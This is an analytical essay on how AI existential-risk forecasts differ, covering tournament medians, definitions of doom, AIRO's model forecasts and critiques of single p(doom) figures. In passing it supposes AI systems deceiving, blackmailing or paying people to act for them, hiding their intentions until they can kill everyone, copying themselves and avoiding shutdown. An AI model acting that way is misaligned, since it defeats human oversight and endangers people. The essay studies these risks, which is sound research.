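The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants about two levels of harm from AI. It ran from June to October 2022 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, combined 80 superforecasters with 89 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The experts included AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

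Participants forecast and discussed in four stages, and had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. People who are good at this also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether their forecasts over many decades are accurate too.

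One AI question was about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and another was about extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median answers for 2100. The last two columns compare the groups.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 points |
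| Extinction due to AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 points |

The gap between the groups grows as a ratio but shrinks in percentage points as the threshold rises from catastrophe to extinction. The difference in points is more useful for comparing expected losses, while the ratio shows how differently the groups see a rare event.

Most of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters on extinction seems to come from disagreement about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, with much less disagreement about how a catastrophe would end. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts gave a catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters about 18%. This is a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians needn't match the typical person's ratio.

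Comparing figures for different thresholds can make the gap between the groups look large or small. The experts' figure for catastrophe is 32 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but the experts' figure for extinction is only 1.4 times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe. The second comparison is more informative, even though it makes the groups seem to almost agree. It shows that the experts' median is higher even when their event is stricter, so their median must be higher at both thresholds.

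The superforecasters' curves for nuclear weapons and AI also cross. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction. Which danger is greater in these forecasts therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement within a group. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but one superforecaster initially answered 21.9%.

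Thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe happened before suitably advanced AI existed. That is about twelve times the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, but the two events overlap only partly. A takeover might kill nobody, and terrorists could use AI to kill a billion people without any takeover. Someone could consistently hold both figures if they expected nearly every takeover to leave at least nine tenths of humanity alive.

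Probably few superforecasters thought this. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply and completely, or transform the world just as much, was only 13%. A researcher who had summarised the tournament's results agreed that the two groups would probably still disagree a great deal if they answered the same question, but thought it would be hard to work out by how much.

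The tournament is also old by the standards of AI forecasting. Its experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. One missed date is little evidence about extinction, but is a reason not to quote the 2022 medians as anyone's current view. LEAP's more recent medians use the same death toll, but each is conditional on a particular pace of AI progress, so they can't simply replace the tournament's figures.

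### A shared definition

*Roots of Disagreement* describes a follow-up to the tournament, in which eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

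Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The organisers chose people who disagreed. The sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and the organisers expected everyone in the concerned group to give existential catastrophe more than 10%. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. The project is more useful for testing whether a gap closes when people share a definition and have time for discussion.

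All the forecasters in the project forecast the same event, an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million. Bostrom's concept is much broader, and could include a future in which eight billion people live in comfort under permanent AI rule, which the project's definition excludes.

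At the start, the median sceptic gave this event 0.1% and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their figures, but three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

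The definition still affected some people's answers. One concerned participant lowered their p(doom) from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't immediately kill everyone. They showed no sign of having become less worried about a takeover.

One of the sceptics reread the definition and realised that a disaster this century would count if it led to extinction a hundred years later. Partly for that reason, and partly because of warnings from people who had helped develop AI, the sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%. They then worked out that an economy below $1 trillion would imply that at least roughly 85% of the population had died, and cut the forecast to 0.2%.

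### Wider outcomes and a longer period

The organisers also asked about less extreme outcomes and later dates. These are the median answers, with the end-of-project figures in the first row.

| Event caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 points |
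| Any of six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts in the second row as closer than those in the first. The ratio does fall, from 167 to 32, but the difference grows from 20 percentage points to 31. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to kill most people than to cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps because survivors in remote places would be hard to reach. But their 1% is still far below 32%, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

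Three of the six bad outcomes are extinction, caused by deliberate misuse by people, deliberate action by AI, or accident. A fourth is the loss of more than half the population. In the last two, most people survive but human well-being falls below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, either because people use AI to cause great harm or because AI lowers well-being without anyone intending it. Well-being is measured as the average life evaluation in the median country, which was about 5.7 in 2020–22.

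The sceptics gave the two kinds of miserable survival by 2100 probabilities of 4% and 2.5%, higher than the concerned group's 2% and 1%. They gave the three routes to extinction less than 0.1% in total, while the concerned group gave 12% to just one of them, deliberate extinction by AI. So most of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from futures with survivors, while much of the concerned group's 35% comes from extinction. Unlike D's and E's curves, the two groups' curves don't cross, because the concerned group's extra probability of extinction is far larger than the sceptics' extra probability of misery.

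The groups also expected the harm at different times.

| When one of the six outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The 30% and 40% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the three periods instead gives almost 40% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group, which would leave almost no gap. Because these are medians, the sceptics' column adds up to nearly 110%, so the 10-point gap is only approximate.

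The Forecasting Research Institute treats the narrower gap as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and a broader range of harms. That is a fair reading of the totals, and it corrects the impression that the sceptics thought AI would be harmless. But the totals combine very different beliefs. The sceptics think that a disaster, if it happens, would probably come after 2100, while the other group thinks it would probably come this century and puts much of its probability on extinction. Two people can agree on the probability of a broad enough category by accident, just as forecasters with very different severity distributions can share a p(doom). Governments deciding what to do in the next few years would still get estimates of 7.6% from the sceptics and 35% from the other group for the rest of this century.

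None of the six outcomes covers a loss of control in which people still live comfortably. Participants separately estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't think such a displacement would necessarily be bad. But anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as doom, and sets no deadline, could read the median sceptic's answers as a high p(doom), even though that group's figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%.

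### Why the gap survived

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would happen next. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Many sceptics expected AI to take a long time to master the last few per cent of tasks, as it has with the hardest parts of driving. They also thought AI would need much better robots before it could control physical resources. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group replied that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own improvement.

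Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about an AI's goals. The sceptics argued that an AI could want almost anything, and that few possible goals would require killing everyone. The concerned participants answered that an AI could kill people without wanting them dead, as a side effect of using the planet for something else.

The two sides also started from different precedents. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the arrival of humans on most continents, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. Even with a shared definition of catastrophe, they could still disagree about which precedent is the better guide.

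Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers by the end of 2030 would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by then that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each group, from 22.7 points to an expected 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned person becoming slightly less worried if the answer was no. Very little of the disagreement was therefore about anything participants expected to observe by 2030.

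Forecasters with similar overall views could also disagree sharply about particular futures. One question asked about "transformative" economic growth by 2070, defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in some year. Here are the answers of two concerned participants, called Vincent and Stella in the study. The last column is the average implied by the other columns.

| Participant | Chance of such growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
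|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |

Vincent is more worried than Stella overall, but less worried than her if very fast growth doesn't happen. He reasoned that useful AI and dangerous AI would have a lot in common, so very fast growth would be a bad sign. Stella had noticed that the question excluded growth produced by AI outside human control, so any growth that counted would show that people could control very powerful systems, which is reassuring. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how much weight each of them gave to that exclusion.

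Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what it meant that the sceptics hadn't changed their forecasts. One commenter argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that it isn't good enough. Another suggested that the concerned group relied on complicated arguments because it was predicting a break with history, which nobody can do by pointing to past cases.

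The sceptics' judgement deserves some weight, since plausible stories about the future are usually wrong. But most evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill applies to forecasts about AI in 2100.

### One million deaths or 800 million

Studies with different thresholds are much harder to compare. The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that its experts' judgements broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. A footnote explains that comparison with forecasting tournaments is difficult because the study's definition of "catastrophic" starts at 1 million deaths and the tournament's at about 800 million. The footnote gives tournament probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below the 21.5% the Delphi experts gave to catastrophic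 harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

The difference in death tolls could account for the whole gap between the forecasts. Suppose the Delphi experts' 21.5% referred only to deaths, and the probability of a larger toll fell according to a power law. Raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million deaths would then reduce 21.5% to 0.35% with a tail index of about 0.6, and to 0.01% with an index of about 1.15. Neither index is absurd, so a person could consistently agree with both the Delphi panel and the tournament's forecasters.

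This doesn't prove that the two groups agree, and the threshold isn't the only thing that differs:

- The Delphi definition also covers harms that needn't kill anyone.
- The Delphi percentages are means, while the tournament's usual figures are medians. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median.
- The tournament took place in 2022 and the Delphi study in late 2025, after three years of rapid progress in AI.

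The forecasters may also disagree about the risk itself. The Delphi study notes that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Readers cannot tell from either source's figures how much of the difference comes from disagreement and how much from the definitions, because the higher figure also uses the looser threshold.

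Even citing a single tournament can mislead. The Delphi study's introduction says the tournament's forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high.

### The same words put to different respondents

Using the same wording prevents one kind of mismatch. Kauk's study gave 241 language models the same description of the event that AI researchers read in the 2023 survey. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large.

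It is still unclear which group gave higher estimates overall. The models' median is 10%, twice the researchers' 5%, but their mean is 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high answers and hardly any models did.

Even with identical wording, the question is ambiguous because it sets no deadline and combines extinction with severe disempowerment. The context also differed, because the models' instructions went on to ask for the most likely cause and described four options, including AIs that seek power or deceive people. A model processes the whole message before it answers, so these descriptions could have affected the percentage. In the researcher survey, the version of the question that named loss of control had a median of 10%, the same as the models' median. This may be a coincidence, but Kauk's design can't rule out that the list affected the models'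 answers.

A model could also give different answers to the same message. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. Only a little over half the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between runs. Averaging the five answers made the results much more reliable.

The agreement among the models is weak evidence about AI risk, because they are probably repeating published polls. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. They still differed systematically, with a typical estimate of 7% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable.

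For the Harvard event in March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares changed the researchers' question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced the open answer with seven labelled ranges, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60%.

The assumption added at Harvard, that companies would be free from outside interference, could matter a great deal. Christiano more than tripled one of his estimates when he imagined a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover. But the Harvard assumption was weaker, because the companies might still take their own precautions. It also seems too small a change to explain why the audience's median was about ten times the researchers'.

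Self-selection probably explains much of the rest, since people who go to an evening lecture about human extinction from AI are unlikely to be typical. The same survey included a question, worded as in two earlier polls, about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The passage of time can't explain the whole pattern, because the undergraduates answered later than the voters and agreed less.

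The 89 people who answered both before and after the event allow a closer comparison, because the people and the wording stayed the same. Their mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range, to 60–80%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one.

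Although the question's wording stayed the same, a change in how people read it might explain these shifts. Someone who arrived thinking that "severe disempowerment" meant slavery could leave thinking it included a comfortable life under AI rule, and raise their figure without expecting a different future. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was the speaker and helped run the survey, although the answers were anonymous.

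### How much of a gap comes from definitions

When two forecasters' curves cross, there is no single answer to how much of their disagreement is only about the definition of doom. Suppose D counts both extinction and disempowerment as doom and reports 32%, while E counts only extinction and reports 8%, a gap of 24 points.

If E adopts D's definition, E's figure rises to 12% and the gap falls to 20 points, so definitions seem to account for only 4 of the 24 points. If D adopts E's definition instead, D's figure falls to 2%, which is 6 points below E's. Definitions then seem to account for 30 points, more than the original gap. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because D and E disagree about how likely disempowerment is, so including it changes D's figure much more than E's.

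The solution is to compare the two forecasters at each threshold separately. Sometimes a large gap remains at every threshold. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median of 12% for catastrophe was 32 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction, but much of that gap comes from the mismatched definitions. When the definitions match, the experts' median is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. In *Roots of Disagreement*, both groups answered the same question from the start, and their final medians still differed by a factor of 167.

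Forecasters who give different probabilities for the same outcome may still want to respond to it in much the same way. One of the sceptics in that project gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity by 2100, but thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of such a disaster as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

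## What a fuller statement of risk contains, and the case against giving one

Forecasters could avoid most of these mismatches by giving six probabilities instead of one and stating the period and conditions that apply to all six. Christiano's 2023 breakdown comes close, but it has no figure for extinction or for very good outcomes.

### A six-line report

Here is such a report from an invented forecaster. The figures cover harm that AI causes by the end of 2100. They allow for the precautions people will probably take, and they don't assume that anyone builds superintelligence. Deaths are totals for the whole period, not for a single event.

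| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills at least 1 million people | 25% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% |
| Extinction | 4% |
| Disempowerment, with survivors | 12% |
| Curtailed potential, with survivors | 20% |
| A very good outcome | 35% |

In a very good outcome, humanity keeps its long-term prospects and people live far better than they do today. Disempowerment and curtailed potential count if the permanent loss begins by 2100 and some humans are still alive then.

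This forecaster's p(doom) is 4% if only extinction counts and 9% if the death of a tenth of humanity is enough. It is 16% for extinction or disempowerment, and 24% for existential catastrophe (extinction or curtailed potential). Readers can use whichever figure they need. From the three death figures, they can also work out that the expected number of deaths is between about 360 million and 850 million. With the extinction figure alone, the range would be 320 million to nearly 8 billion.

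Disempowerment needs to be listed separately because people disagree about whether it is doom. About four in five respondents to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the small forum poll described earlier, did not count it. It may also call for different precautions. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* points out that what stops an AI from killing humans for their atoms may not stop a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington presents a tool that divides the risk by cause rather than by outcome. Users set a probability for each threat pathway, then see how much the total depends on each assumption and where they differ from other people.

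Anyone can check the six lines for consistency:

- A higher death toll can't be more likely than a lower one, so extinction can never be likelier than the death of a tenth of humanity. Here the figures fall from 25% to 9% to 4%.
- A later deadline can't lower a probability. If the forecaster also gives a figure for extinction by 2050, it must be 4% or less.
- Outcomes that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100%. Extinction, curtailed potential and a very good outcome add up to 59%. The other 41% covers futures in which humanity keeps its prospects but life isn't dramatically better.
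- Outcomes that overlap require another number. Some futures involve both disempowerment and curtailed potential, so the chance of extinction or either of these could be anything from 24% to 36%. If the forecaster puts the overlap at 9%, it is 27%.
- Conditional figures must average out to the overall one. Suppose the forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance, and extinction a 6% chance with it and a 1% chance without it. The overall figure is then 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1%, or 4%.

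These checks can reveal beliefs a forecaster hadn't noticed, though a forecaster can pass them all and still be badly wrong. These figures imply that if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, there is a 44% chance (4/9) that it kills everyone. The AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament suggest about 25%. The forecaster may have a good reason for the higher number, such as expecting most of the deaths to come from a takeover, but should be able to explain it.

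### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Forecasting many outcomes over many periods tires people, which is one reason to have AI models do it. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford's column calls the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook". According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, taking one model per family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

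According to the project's page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four models each choose their own web searches every week, read sources, and submit probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the sources that mattered most. The published forecast is the median of the four.

AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's forecasts, made on 10 September 2026, with the LEAP experts' median answers to similar questions in May and June.

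| Deadline | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must both have been at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's. Less than two weeks later, Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as under 5%. With only four forecasters, one or two changed answers could move the median that far.

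AIRO also includes a separate question about disempowerment, and others about smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. Each model forecasts how the risks would change if AI improved faster than it had forecast. When the forecasts assumed a March 2027 capability score at each model's own 75th percentile, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

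The smaller harms don't form an exceedance curve for deaths, because each threshold also has an equivalent in illness or economic damage. One AIRO threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which works out to $2.2 million per death. The Delphi study's catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, only $100,000 per death. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic in the Delphi study but fall short of that AIRO threshold.

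Thresholds like these are easy to misreport. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", and did not mention money. The six-line report uses deaths alone for this reason. Forecasting specialists make similar mistakes. The AIRO announcement attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, but Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly".

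It is hard to know how far to trust the AI forecasters. The institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that this success may not carry over to questions that are conditional, long-range, or about AI itself, and AIRO depends on all three kinds. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions. Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one.

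### From small losses to large ones

Harford sees an advantage in forecasting disasters of differing severity, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. Astronomers, for example, have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe would hit (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

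Suppose that over some future decade 100 AI accidents each kill at least 1,000 people, and the death tolls fit a power law with a tail index of 0.5. The chance that the next such accident kills at least 800 million people is then

(1,000 / 800 million)^0.5,

or about 0.11%. Even with 100 accidents to go on, the index could easily be 0.4 or 0.6, which would make the answer 0.44% or 0.03%. The estimate is rough, but it is far better than having no data.

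The method fails if extinction has a separate cause. Let a be the chance that an ordinary AI accident grows until it kills everyone, and s the chance that, if this doesn't happen, an AI hides its intentions until it can kill everyone at once. Then

P(extinction) = a + (1 − a)s.

Accident records provide information about a but not about s. If two people agree that a is 0.1%, but one thinks s is zero and the other thinks it is 10%, their probabilities of extinction are 0.1% and 10.1%. Both expect the same accidents, so the records can't show which of them is right.

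*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes this argument in general terms. When new evidence arrives, a person should multiply their odds of one theory over another by the ratio of the probabilities the two theories gave that evidence. If both predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same evidence can also push people in opposite directions. When a new model finds a large number of unknown software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, while another sees a warning that will lead to regulation in time.

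The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter, which seems too strong to us. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance in every decade gives humanity only a 35% chance of surviving a century, so a safe century would be evidence against their estimate. The argument does apply to the years before anyone builds an AI that could kill everyone, which is when people have to decide what to do.

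Smaller disasters can still be informative if the two sides disagree about how likely they are. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. They also disagree about the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, which the sceptic puts at 1% and the worried person at 80%. If the attack happens, Hickman supposes, the sceptic's estimate of extinction rises to 1 in 1,000 and the worried person's to 10.2%.

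The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's original figure. The most they could consistently move to is 1 in 10,000. Hickman's point still holds after this correction, since the attack would surprise the sceptic and should change their mind much more.

### Numbers without a validated method

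Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any probability of existential risk from AI. They reissued their essay in 2026 because they considered the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a government that restricts what people do owes them a justification. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement, but they argue that none of these is available for human extinction from AI. We can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Asteroid impacts follow known physics, but AI risk depends on future technology and politics.

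Their most original argument is about track records. Suppose that forecaster F always gives the true probability, and that G does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, F's average advantage is around 0.01 on those events and around 0.0001 over all events. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show that F is better, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. G could therefore report every one-in-a-million risk as 1% without anyone being able to tell from G's record.

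This is a strong reason not to assume that someone who is good at forecasting elections is also good at forecasting extinction. But it applies just as much to a p(doom) that means extinction as to the extinction line in a fuller report. It applies less to the chance that AI kills a million people, because past wars, epidemics and industrial accidents are some guide to that, and a probability such as 25% is not in the tail. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see value in forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Splitting the figure separates the estimates with some evidence behind them from those with very little.

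Still, six unsupported numbers can look more scientific than one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. A table with 9% in one row and 12% in the next suggests that the figures come from a model precise enough to distinguish them. We think this false impression of precision is the best objection to the fuller report. Asking about several bad outcomes may also inflate the answers through partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options listed.

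Forecasters can reduce the false precision by adding a range and a reason to each line. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise ask them to explain their process and evidence. The invented forecaster might write that the chance of extinction is 4% but could easily be 1% or 10%, and that the figure is based almost entirely on arguments about takeover. Policymakers could then at least see which numbers are little more than guesses.

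Policy advice that leaves out the numbers still relies on a judgement about how likely harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman replies that "negligible" is a vague probability, and asks how large the increase would be. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that if nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also work well if it turns out to be high.

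Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also gives an example of a numerical forecast doing better than a verbal one. The site's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for numerical forecasts of wars, but forecasters could check this forecast within weeks, so it doesn't show that they can estimate the risk of extinction.

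Disempowerment and curtailed potential are also hard to verify, because both have to be permanent. *Unprecedented Catastrophes* points out that no finite record can establish that humanity will never recover. Any rule that classifies outcomes at a fixed date will misclassify some futures. A forecaster could specify "no recovery within 1,000 years" instead, but would then count some very long disasters as permanent. This is an objection to those two lines of the report, and equally to any single p(doom) that includes them, but it doesn't apply to death tolls.

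### Dropping the term or keeping it short

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues for dropping the term altogether because it is ambiguous, persuades few people, and has become a sign of group membership among those who worry about AI. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easy to dismiss. King notes that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without centring the discussion on probabilities. He suggests naming the exact events when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

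The complaint about ambiguity supports splitting the number. The complaint about persuasion applies to any percentage, and a table of six would probably put off a general audience more than one would. A commenter replied that when the risk is described in plain language, people can answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without probabilities. King accepts that, but would let the other person bring up probabilities. Another commenter thought that believing AI might kill everyone marks someone as part of a group far more strongly than using the term "p(doom)" does. If so, dropping the term would do little to reduce the hostility.

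Harford doubts that exchanging figures helps people discuss AI at all. He tells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered what kinds of computer people would buy. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. Six probabilities, like one, don't describe how a disaster would unfold or what would stop it. Separate figures may still prompt better questions, because someone who gives 4% to extinction and 12% to disempowerment can expect to be asked why the two differ.

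A single figure is quick to give, and it roughly sorts people into those who think the danger is tiny, serious or overwhelming. The sorting works for the invented forecaster, whose possible answers run from 4% to 24%, but it fails for forecaster D, who could answer 2% or 32%.

A single figure can also get people's attention in a way that a table probably can't. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he avoided the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he wondered, could he look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk? He also calculates, using only one probability, that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight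 million lives in expectation.

Both examples depend on the reader knowing that the event is extinction, which Gowers specifies in his opening paragraph. "A 4% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100" is nearly as short as "a p(doom) of 4%" and much harder to misunderstand.
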